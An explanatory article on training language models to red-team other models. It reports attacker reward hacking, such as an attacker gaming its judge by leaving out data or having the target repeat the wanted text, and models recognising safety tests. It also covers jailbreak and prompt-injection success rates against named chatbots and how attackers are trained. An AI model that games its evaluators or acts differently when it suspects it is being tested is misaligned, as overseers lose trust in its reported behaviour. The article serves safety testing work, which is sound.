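# Why it is hard to train language models to ask probing questions of other models

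## How one language model is used to test another

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Red teaming one means writing inputs that might make it produce something the developer does not want, such as an insult or a stranger's phone number. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide distinguishes red teaming, which probes how a system behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs, from ordinary evaluations, which measure whether it behaves as its makers intend.

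Developers now use a second language model to write many of the questions that test the first. Training this second model to write good questions is hard because nearly all of its early attempts can fail, training then tends to make it repeat the few that work, and learning to answer questions does not fully teach a model to ask them.

### Why developers automate

People tested language models by hand first, and still do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published a dataset of 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Only the models further trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other types were about as easy to break at the largest size as at the smallest. Companies train their chatbots on human feedback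 too, so finding each failure by hand will likely take more effort as models improve.

Hand-written tests also miss some failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper behind much of the later work, begins with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. According to the paper, Microsoft took Tay down within 16 hours, after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

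OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) adds a newer reason: developers want to train the target on attacks, and people cannot write enough of them or make them varied enough. GPT‑Red is itself a model trained to attack. In a test where attackers planted instructions in material that GPT‑5.1 read while working, GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. So the difficulties of training an attacker can be overcome, at least by a developer willing to pay for it. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training.

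### The loop

The set-up has three roles. The attacker writes probing prompts, which are inputs intended to reveal how another model behaves and need not be questions. The target is the model under test. The judge decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure.

A round begins with the attacker writing a prompt, either freely or toward a set goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the attacker receives a goal, such as getting the target to generate malware, and writes prompts to achieve it. The target then replies as it would to any user. The loop needs only the text of that reply, so a tester can run it on a closed commercial model. Finally, the judge reads the reply and returns a score. A few lines of code can detect some failures, such as a reply that contains a social security number, but detecting offensiveness requires another trained model.

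So far the loop only sorts prompts. Developers can also use the score to train the attacker, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces an output, something outside the model gives that output a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less so. It doesn't require examples of good outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the best-known use, in which developers sample a chatbot's replies and rate them with a model of human preferences. Training an attacker requires only a different source of reward. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the DeepMind work, told Filan (2022), in *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that his team reused its existing code almost unchanged. They showed the attacker's output to the target,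 ran the classifier on the reply, and used the result as the reward.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia against the safety filters around financial-services models. Each round takes 4 goals and produces 12 attacks for each. A judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's policy, and the attack's reward is 1 minus that score. The trainer subtracts the average reward of the 12 attacks on the same goal, then divides by their standard deviation plus 0.1. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update makes the attacker more or less likely to produce that attack. Suppose one attack in a group gets a reward of 1 and the other eleven get 0. The successful attack has an advantage of about 2.4 and the others about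 −0.2, so the attacker shifts markedly toward the successful one. If all twelve get 0, every advantage is 0. Liu and colleagues drop such groups from the update because they carry no information.

Left alone, this procedure pushes the attacker toward anything that scores, however odd. Both the DeepMind team and the bank therefore added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its usual form, training maximises

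average reward − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference),

where the reference is typically the attacker as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the price of moving away from it. The divergence is an average, over the attacker's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. An output that is now a hundred times likelier contributes ln 100, or about 4.6. An output to which the reference gives zero probability is out of reach altogether. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs that exploit the judge's errors.

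Irving told Filan that the judge can make many mistakes as long as it misses few real failures. The loop then works as a filter, cutting a large stream of questions down to a number that people can check. This is persuasive if the judge only sorts questions, but when its score is also the reward, a false alarm rewards the attacker for an attack that did not work. Liu and colleagues found cases where their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, had credited a violation of the intended policy that never happened. In another task, the attacker had to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector, and it could appear to succeed by leaving the data out. The bank's system now gives no credit for that. They add that a judge's mistake does not by itself show that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

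### The Gopher experiment

Perez and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The target was Gopher with a hand-written passage placed before each conversation to make it act as a chatbot. The attacker was Gopher with a different opening text. Irving's reason for using the same model in both roles was symmetry, since the two then share whatever the attacker needs to know about its target. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, which the team trained to recognise offensive replies using conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. It classified 84.5% of labelled examples correctly, so the percentages below count replies that the judge flagged, some of them wrongly.

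The attacker's job was to write questions that could open a casual conversation. The team compared four ways of getting them.

In zero-shot generation, the attacking model receives the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continues the list, without examples or further training. This method produced half a million distinct questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444, even though nobody had aimed the questions at any weakness.

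Few-shot generation places five of those questions in the attacker's prompt as examples to imitate, without changing the attacker's parameters. The chance of picking a question grows exponentially with the judge's score for its reply. At the team's setting, a question whose reply the judge rated 90% likely to be offensive was about 3,000 times more likely to be picked than one whose reply was rated 10% likely.

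Supervised learning changes the attacker model's weights. The team trained the attacker to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through the data to keep some variety in its questions.

The team then trained that supervised attacker with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. The reward rose steeply as that probability approached 1, and an output without a question mark received a fixed negative reward. The team tried three values of α, the strength of the KL penalty. A lower α gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the starting model.

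The table gives the results of Perez and colleagues, along with those for questions the paid human adversaries wrote. Its last column gives the percentage of unique three-word sequences in the questions, a rough measure of their variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
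| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty (α = 0.4), questions from the model trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies slightly more often than questions written by people, though they were somewhat less varied. They were also less often offensive themselves, while over a third of the human questions were. Lowering the penalty to 0.3 tripled the rate of offensive replies but made the questions much more repetitive. At that setting, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the model kept asking, in different wordings, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

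This line of attack predated reinforcement learning. When the team sorted the zero-shot failures into 100 clusters by wording, one cluster held questions about becoming invisible or acting without consequences. Half a million untrained attempts had exposed this weakness, and reinforcement learning then trained the questioning model to ask about little else.

### What makes a probing prompt good

The 78% were the best questions in the experiment by the measure used in training, but they seem worse when judged by what a tester needs from a probing prompt.

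A good test prompt has to make the target model fail, and the judge has to be right to call it a failure. The prompt should also differ from earlier ones, because after one question about invisibility has exposed a weakness, more questions like it mostly confirm that weakness.

A good prompt is also plausible. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed natural language because it represents failures that users might encounter, unlike the nonsense strings that some automatic search methods find. Plausibility matters for another reason with newer models, which can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested. The researcher then no longer sees how they behave in general. Anthropic has assessed every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, a toolbox in which an "auditor" model simulates scenarios and a judge scores the transcripts. Petri's latest version can run the tests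 with the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment.

Finally, the tester should learn something from the prompt. From the clusters of failures, Perez and colleagues learned that the chatbot went along with dubious premises, which suggested adding examples of a speaker rejecting such a premise to its opening text. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times. Even failed attacks can be informative if they are varied enough, whereas repeating one failed question a thousand times would reveal little about the overall risk. When the team generated questions asking for home addresses, only one reply contained an address, which was apparently made up, and they concluded that the risk was low.

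The basic loop rewards the tester only for success. The KL penalty indirectly helps keep the tester's questions varied and plausible, but nothing rewards the tester for what it learns.

### Three difficulties

Gopher was an easy target. It failed on about one in 27 unaimed questions, or 3.7%, so training had plenty of successful attempts to learn from. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, according to OpenAI. The two rates measure different kinds of failure, so they are not strictly comparable, but they can illustrate how a target's failure rate affects an attacker's training. In a loop that makes 48 attempts a round, as the bank's does, a 3.7% rate produces nearly two successes per round. At 0.05%, only about one round in 42 contains any success. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero for nearly every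 attempt. If the attacker never succeeds, training has no successful behavior to reinforce.

Once an attacker starts to succeed, its attacks become repetitive. This is called mode collapse, in which training leaves a model producing a few similar outputs instead of the many that would work. The Gopher attacker was an early case, and later attackers had the same problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. A stronger KL penalty helps, but the setting in the table that kept most of the variety also cut the success rate by two thirds.

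The remaining difficulty is that a model that is good at answering questions may not be good at asking them. Perez and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test using a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, a fortieth of the full model's size, as the attacker. Its questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, against 3.7% for the full model's, and were more varied. This is weak evidence, since it is one comparison on an easy target, but it is consistent with how the two tasks differ. An answering model is given a question and must produce a reply, while an attacker starts with the kind of reply it is meant to draw out and must find a question that would make another model give it.

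## Finding a prompt is the reverse of answering one

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far, and then picks one. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply y, the probability of the whole reply is

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

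where the bar means "given". Answering a prompt means drawing a sample from p(y|x). Training prepares a model for exactly this, and each sample costs one run.

An attacker works in the other direction, starting with a reply and looking for a prompt that produces it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in general terms, using a utility function U that gives every reply a number, for example 1 if it contains a home address and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to find the prompt for which the target model's replies have the highest average U. The target can compute how likely a reply is for a given prompt, but it has no list of the prompts that lead to a given reply.

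### Why the reverse direction is harder

Modern vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, and a vocabulary that large allows more than 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to try every possible prompt once prompts are longer than one token. There are just as many possible replies, but an answering model doesn't have to search through them, because at every step it has a usable probability for each next token. An attacker also writes token by token, but it learns whether its opening words were any good only after it has finished the prompt and the target has replied.

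Many prompts can also lead to the same reply. Skapars and colleagues measured how often a search could recover the exact prompt behind a reply, using random prompts of at most three tokens and a 33-million-parameter model whose internals were fully accessible to the search. From the text alone, the search found the prompt 0.7% of the time for one-token replies and 16.7% for 100-token replies. When it also had the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at each position, it succeeded between 94% and 99.9% of the time, so the text of a reply evidently leaves out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the same kind of information to recover hidden prompts, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

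This partly helps a tester, since any prompt that triggers the failure will do. But it makes training harder, because there is no single correct prompt to teach.

The only way to check a candidate prompt is to run the target on it. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had the target generate text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result. The new model learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so given a reply, it writes a prompt from last token to first. That prompt is still only a guess until someone feeds it to the target and compares the new reply with the original. Because targets usually sample their replies, one run may not be enough. A prompt that triggers a failure in one run out of a hundred will usually look harmless on the first.

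### Bayes' rule with three prompts

Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x) / p(y)

The prior, p(x), is how likely the prompt is before anyone sees the reply. The result, the posterior p(x|y), is how likely it is, given the reply, that this prompt produced it. The denominator, p(y), is the sum of p(x) × p(y|x) over every possible prompt.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes claims to have a human body, and its users send only three kinds of message. The numbers in this example are invented.

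| Prompt | Share of messages | Chance of the claim | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a recipe | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.000949 | 14% |
| Asks about the chatbot's weekend | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.005000 | 73% |
| Tells the chatbot to play a human character | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.000900 | 13% |

The products add up to 0.00685, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. An attacker that maximizes only the chance of success will choose the role-play instruction, which works nine times out of ten, but the tester learns almost nothing from it. Most of the posterior probability is on the question about the weekend, which causes most of the failures in actual use. The posterior also includes the recipe request, where the failure is rare but would surprise a user most.

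The sum is easy to compute for three prompts but not for 10⁵⁰. Rejection sampling can sample from the posterior without computing the sum. It draws prompts from the prior, runs the target on each, and keeps those that produce the behaviour. On average, it takes 1/p(y) runs to get one hit, which is 146 runs in the example and 100,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Each run may also need a judge to read the reply.

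### Training an attacker on swapped pairs

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built their method around the difference between answering a prompt and finding one. Their attacker, called an investigator, takes a description of the desired reply and writes a prompt meant to produce it. The goal can be an exact string or a rubric, meaning a question about the reply that a judge can answer. They train one investigator for a whole range of replies, so the compute-heavy search happens during training and each new goal afterwards needs only a few samples. The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024.

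The team collected training data in the easy direction, by running the target model on existing prompts and storing each prompt with its reply. They then made the reply the input and the prompt the text to predict. They used a million such pairs for ordinary web text. For chat, they used 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

If the prompts in the data resemble those that users send, an attacker trained to predict them from the replies learns an approximation of p(x|y) without having to compute the sum over all prompts. But rare behaviours hardly appear in the data. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear about once among the WildChat pairs. After this stage, the attacker wrote prompts on the right subject, but they seldom produced the exact reply. When the team asked for specific harmful sentences, the attacker succeeded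 on 2.6% of them.

The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other. For web text, the attacker wrote five candidate prompts for each wanted reply. The team computed p(y|x) for each candidate, the probability that the target would give the wanted reply, and paired better candidates with worse ones. If x⁺ is the better prompt and x⁻ the worse, training maximises the average of

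log σ( β log [p_new(x⁺|y) / p_ref(x⁺|y)] − β log [p_new(x⁻|y) / p_ref(x⁻|y)] )

where p_new is the attacker in training, p_ref is the attacker before this round, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the attacker raises the probability of the better prompt, relative to where it started, by more than that of the worse one. The comparison involves only two prompts for the same reply, so the unmanageable sum in Bayes' rule cancels out. It also works when both prompts fail. If one makes the wanted reply a one-in-a-million event and the other a one-in-a-billion event, training can still prefer the first. That requires the target's token probabilities, which an open-weight model supplies.

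### Reward, entropy and fluency

Li and colleagues write the whole aim as one objective, to be maximised:

average log p(y|x) + β₁ × H(attacker) − β₂ × H(attacker, target)

The first term is the reward, which is high when the target is likely to give the wanted reply. The second, H(attacker), is the entropy of the attacker's prompts, which measures how widely the attacker spreads its probability over different prompts. The third is a cross-entropy, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the target assigns to the prompt. Gibberish gets a very low probability and so a large penalty, which keeps the prompts fluent.

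If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the objective equals the average of log p(y) minus the KL divergence between the attacker's distribution and the true posterior p(x|y). The attacker can't change log p(y), so it scores highest when it matches the posterior. In the three-prompt example, an attacker that always writes the role-play instruction scores ln 0.0009, or −7.0. One that always asks about the weekend scores −5.3, and one that follows the posterior scores −5.0, the maximum.

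Lower values of β give the reward more influence. The role-play instruction has a reward of −0.1, and the question about the weekend has a reward of −2.3. If both weights are 0.1, the best possible attacker in the example writes something other than the role-play instruction only about once in 70 million attempts.

Something similar happened in the experiments with DPO, which corresponds to the case where the two weights are equal. Some runs settled on prompts that told the target to repeat after the user and then supplied the wanted reply word for word. This works for almost any string because language models tend to copy text in their prompt. Such prompts fully satisfy the reward, but a tester learns from them only that the target can copy.

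### Penalising what earlier attackers found

One remedy, among several that researchers have tried, is to train a series of attackers and make each avoid the prompts of those before it. After the first round of DPO, Li and colleagues went back to the attacker they had trained on swapped pairs and trained it again with a new reward:

log p(y|x) − λ log p_old(x|y)

where p_old is the average of the attackers trained so far and λ is β₁ − β₂. A prompt that the earlier attackers would often write gets little from the second term, while one they would almost never write gets a large bonus. The team set λ to 0.5 for web text. At that value, a prompt that is 10,000 times less likely under the old attackers can win even if it is nearly 100 times worse at drawing out the reply.

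The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method. The entropy term makes the objective curved and awkward to maximise directly. Frank–Wolfe replaces the curved part with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the easier problem, mixes the result into the current solution, and repeats. The penalty on old prompts comes from this approximation of the entropy. The final attacker is a mixture that picks one of the trained attackers at random to write the prompt.

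For web text, the first round of training produced prompts that repeated the wanted string. Prompts from the next round began with a table of relevant facts, and those from a later round were passages that the wanted string would naturally continue. The table below gives the results on 4,096 strings. Scores are based on the log-probability of the wanted reply, so values nearer zero are better. "Best" means the best of several prompts for the same string.

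| Attacker | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO gave the best average and cut the entropy by more than half. The mixture was worse on average but had the best top score, because different strategies worked on different strings. The mixture is therefore better for a tester who can make several attempts at each goal, and plain DPO is better for one who has a single attempt.

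In the experiments on harmful replies, the attacker produced by 15 rounds of DPO sometimes had so little entropy that it worked poorly as a penalty. An attacker that writes only a handful of prompts presumably assigns almost no probability to close variants of them, so the next attacker can avoid the penalty by writing one of those variants. The team instead used the attacker from the second round, which tended to follow the same strategy with more variation.

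### Results by target

Li and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests and sentences. For each goal, the attacker wrote 25 prompts, and they kept the one that made the wanted reply most probable on Llama-3.1 8B. They then tried the same prompts on models that the attacker had never trained against. The success rates below are shares of goals, for an attacker trained with one round of Frank–Wolfe, which is the same as DPO. The swapped pairs came from WildChat, except in the "synthetic start" column, where they came from UltraChat, a synthetic dataset.

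| Target | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic start | Exact harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 98% | 88% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, system setting | 28% | 0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o, user setting | 16% | 8% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 11.9% |

All of these targets date from 2024. The figures for harmful requests cover only 50 goals and rely on a GPT-4 grader that produces some false positives. The attacker hardly ever failed against the model it trained on, but it failed most of the time against the closed models. Without WildChat, its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to zero. The team ran this comparison because WildChat contains messages from real users, some of whom may have been trying to break a chatbot. The result suggests that part of the attacker's success on closed models came from strategies people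 had already worked out.

The attacker's size mattered less than one might expect. An attacker with one billion parameters got the eight-billion-parameter target to produce all of the harmful sentences, and succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests. Similarly, DeepMind found that a small version of Gopher wrote questions at least as effective as the full model's.

Rubrics brought the method closer to ordinary testing. One set was based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls, and the goal was to make the target endorse them. One model wrote a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and another wrote a prompt to elicit that reply. In a separate comparison, this two-stage method scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the prompts that had originally produced the replies. A single model trained to go straight from rubric to prompt scored −1.13, the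 same as a model trained on swapped pairs alone. Working back from a concrete reply seems to have made the search much easier.

With 25 attempts per rubric, the mixture found a working prompt for 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of a second set of rubrics, which described symptoms from a psychiatric manual for the target to display. The attacker trained only on swapped pairs had already reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so preference training added only a few percentage points. Pooling the attackers from three rounds raised the figure for misconceptions to 93%, but that took 75 attempts per rubric, so some of the gain probably came from the extra attempts.

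### How close an attacker gets to the posterior

In theory, repeated Frank–Wolfe rounds approach the posterior. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three members of the same team, tests whether any method can get close to it in practice with a feasible amount of compute. It simplifies the problem by fixing the prompt and asking for replies that show a rare behaviour, such as using a swear word, in the same proportions as the model would naturally produce them. The same mathematics covers prompts if the prompt and reply are sampled together. To find the right answer, the team drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and kept those that showed the behaviour.

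No method in the benchmark came close to the posterior using little compute. Methods without training, such as having a language model write instructions that bring out the behaviour, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and remained far from the posterior. Fine-tuning on collected hits kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but such methods are supposed to avoid the compute needed to collect hits. The benchmark doesn't include the Frank–Wolfe method. Its results show that much remains unsolved even when a simple text pattern can recognise the behaviour with certainty.

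Baker and colleagues tried to avoid searching through prompts. They used small models trained on artificial sequences. Such a model in effect infers which random process produced the text so far and continues accordingly. Their method first finds the processes that would produce the wanted output, then builds a prompt that looks as if it came from one of them. With six-token prompts on one of the two models, a version of the method found the best possible prompt for one of the tasks in every run. On the other model, a conventional search did as well or better. Nobody knows how to list the equivalent processes inside a commercial chatbot, so for now the method has been demonstrated only on toy models.

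Larger projects still rely partly on testing large numbers of prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. One of its methods gradually evolves prompts towards a behaviour, with access to the target's internals, and another generates a great many prompts and tests them.

### Writing a question for a given answer

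All of these experiments depend on the target's habits as well as the attacker's skill. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the reversal without a target. They gave a model an answer and asked it for a question whose only correct answer was the one given. They also gave the same model ordinary questions to compare the two directions.

The test used 16 models and 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. The answers were 900 whole numbers between 100 and 999, 743 numbers attached to some text (such as "523 AD"), 900 well-known facts and 900 obscure ones. Each model wrote one question for each answer, without being shown examples. An automatic grader, which agreed with human graders 90% of the time, decided whether the question had that answer. Early versions of the instructions let models cheat by putting the answer into the question, much as Li and colleagues'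 attackers put the wanted reply into the prompt, so the final version forbade it.

With numbers, the models were far better at answering than at asking. For whole numbers, the gap exceeded 80 percentage points for some models in the LLaMA-3 and Command-R families. With facts, the models were slightly better at asking in 31 of 32 comparisons.

When a model made an error with numbers, it could often do the arithmetic but had not used that ability to choose a question that fit. When GPT-4 had to write a question with the answer 488, it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. When then given that question, it correctly answered 77. Balepur and colleagues gave every model its own questions in this way and report that Claude Opus correctly answered its own invalid question in 33% of cases.

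The models could always have asked a simple valid question, such as "What is 487 plus 1?" for the answer 488. Yet the failed questions often involved several steps, while the valid ones usually needed a single calculation or a simple fact. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is the cause, because people tend to favour complicated output even when it is wrong. The models also repeated questions, although they were not rewarded for doing so. LLaMA-3 70B produced 379 duplicate questions for the whole numbers, even though the target answer kept changing and a question can't have two different correct answers.

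Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at writing questions by only about 15 percentage points, and neither giving it five worked examples nor telling it to check its own question closed the gap. The self-check was a weak test because the model was told to answer its question afterwards but not to write another if the check failed, whereas an attacker in a testing loop can discard a failed prompt and try again.

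A larger limitation is the models' age. All 16 date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o, one of the newest, was already an exception to the inconsistency with numbers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The difference between numbers and facts is more useful. Thousands of questions have the answer "Vincent van Gogh", and a model writing one can choose a fact it knows well, whereas a model answering one has to work with whatever fact the question uses. A whole number also has endless valid questions, but a model has to calculate to make sure that the answer to its question is exactly that number, and a question whose answer is only close is wrong.

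Reversal alone therefore does not prove that asking is always harder than answering. The test also measured only whether a model could write one valid question, which is a narrower skill than choosing a series of questions based on the replies. The comparison suggests that an attacker may easily find a prompt for a broad behaviour with many familiar triggers, but may find it very hard when only a few exact prompts work.

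## How well models ask questions when this is tested directly

After a chatbot's initial training on general text, developers train it to reply to user messages. A model acting as an attacker has to write the user's messages instead, which this later training doesn't cover. Several teams have measured how much that matters.

### Training a model to write the user's messages

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of conversations. After removing near-duplicates, they trained on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied swapped pairs for the investigator attackers. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. The model being trained received this summary and the conversation so far, and learned to predict the user's next message or a marker that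 ends the conversation. A tester can use the summary to steer the simulated user towards a task. The team kept the summaries vague because a model given a complete description mostly repeated it.

They started from two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, that had no assistant training. They then compared the larger result, UserLM-8b, with ordinary assistants instructed to play a user, spread information over several messages, avoid being wordy and make occasional typos. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The figures for real users come from a second collection of conversations.

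| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
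| Keeps to the user's aim | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The F1 score combines the share of real endings the model identified with the share of its own endings that were right, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-4o almost never stopped at the right point.

To test whether a model stays in role, the team had GPT-4o play a user who asks a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o then offered one about 61% of the time, so its instructions to play a user often did not override its habit of answering.

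More capable assistants were not reliably better at this. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures and lost on three, while UserLM-8b beat its one-billion-parameter version on all six. Finished assistants were also worse starting points for user training than raw models. The eight-billion-parameter assistant was a worse starting point than the one-billion-parameter one, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45 on text written by real users. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

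Naous and colleagues then had each simulated user work with GPT-4o on 65 tasks, each a maths word problem or a short Python program. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. A tester who relied on a prompted assistant to play the user would have missed those extra failures.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from realism. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, against 85% for GPT-4o, so its partner had less to work with. It also far more often added requirements that weren't in the task (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Real users do this too, but the comparison didn't include real users attempting the same 65 tasks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a way to check this sort of claim. It matches each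 simulated conversation to a real one with the same task, then compares the two whole sets on eight features, including length, emotion and errors.

### Targets that recognise a test

An unconvincing user can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers "I think you're testing me" during a safety assessment, and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated test, especially when the scenario was strange. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites another study in which the models being tested voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits, which are simulated scenarios like those that Anthropic's Petri runs. These figures count only the suspicions that models stated.

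It is harder to establish how the target's recognition that it is being tested affects the result. In a 2026 project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from. The audits tested for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a trick instead of doing the work. The realism win rate, a measure of how hard an audit is to tell apart from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. In other tests, making Claude models less aware of being tested increased their misaligned behaviour, while in some models from other developers, lower awareness was associated with less concerning behaviour. So a tester can't correct for recognition by assuming it always makes the target look safer.

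*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment similar to that of Naous and colleagues. The researchers trained base models to write prompts like those of WildChat users, and gave Petri's auditor access to these models for audits of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The individual prompts became more realistic, but the complete transcripts were as easy to tell from real ones as before, because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations unfolded unnaturally. This suggests that sounding like a user matters less than deciding what a user would plausibly want and do next.

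Extra computing power helps somewhat. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports a method in which the auditor's side drafts each turn, criticises the draft for realism and revises it, with four of these loops running in parallel. This raised the realism win rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26% and made targets voice suspicion less often. Anthropic had earlier added a classifier to Petri that checks each of the auditor's turns and flags anything implausible.

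### Writing a problem that only one of two models can solve

A good question has to be not only realistic but also hard enough to expose a weakness without being impossible. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this second requirement in mathematics by asking a model to write a problem that exactly one of two other models answers correctly.

The test uses two solvers because a single one would make it trivial. Without knowing anything about a single solver, the asker could get a wrong answer by telling it to guess a number between one and a million, or a right answer by requesting a simple sum. To write a problem that one solver gets right and the other gets wrong, the asker has to judge how difficult its own problem is, and for that it normally needs to know how to solve it.

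Pratt and colleagues used 20 solvers, which made 190 pairs. Seventeen were open-weight models with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters, and three were Gemini Flash models. Each session with a pair began with four probing rounds, in which the asker sent a problem to both solvers and got back a short summary of how each one tackled it. The solvers remembered nothing between rounds. The asker then wrote its final problem without seeing how the solvers did on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved that problem three times to establish the correct answer, and the session counted only if all three answers agreed, which they did more than 99% of the time.

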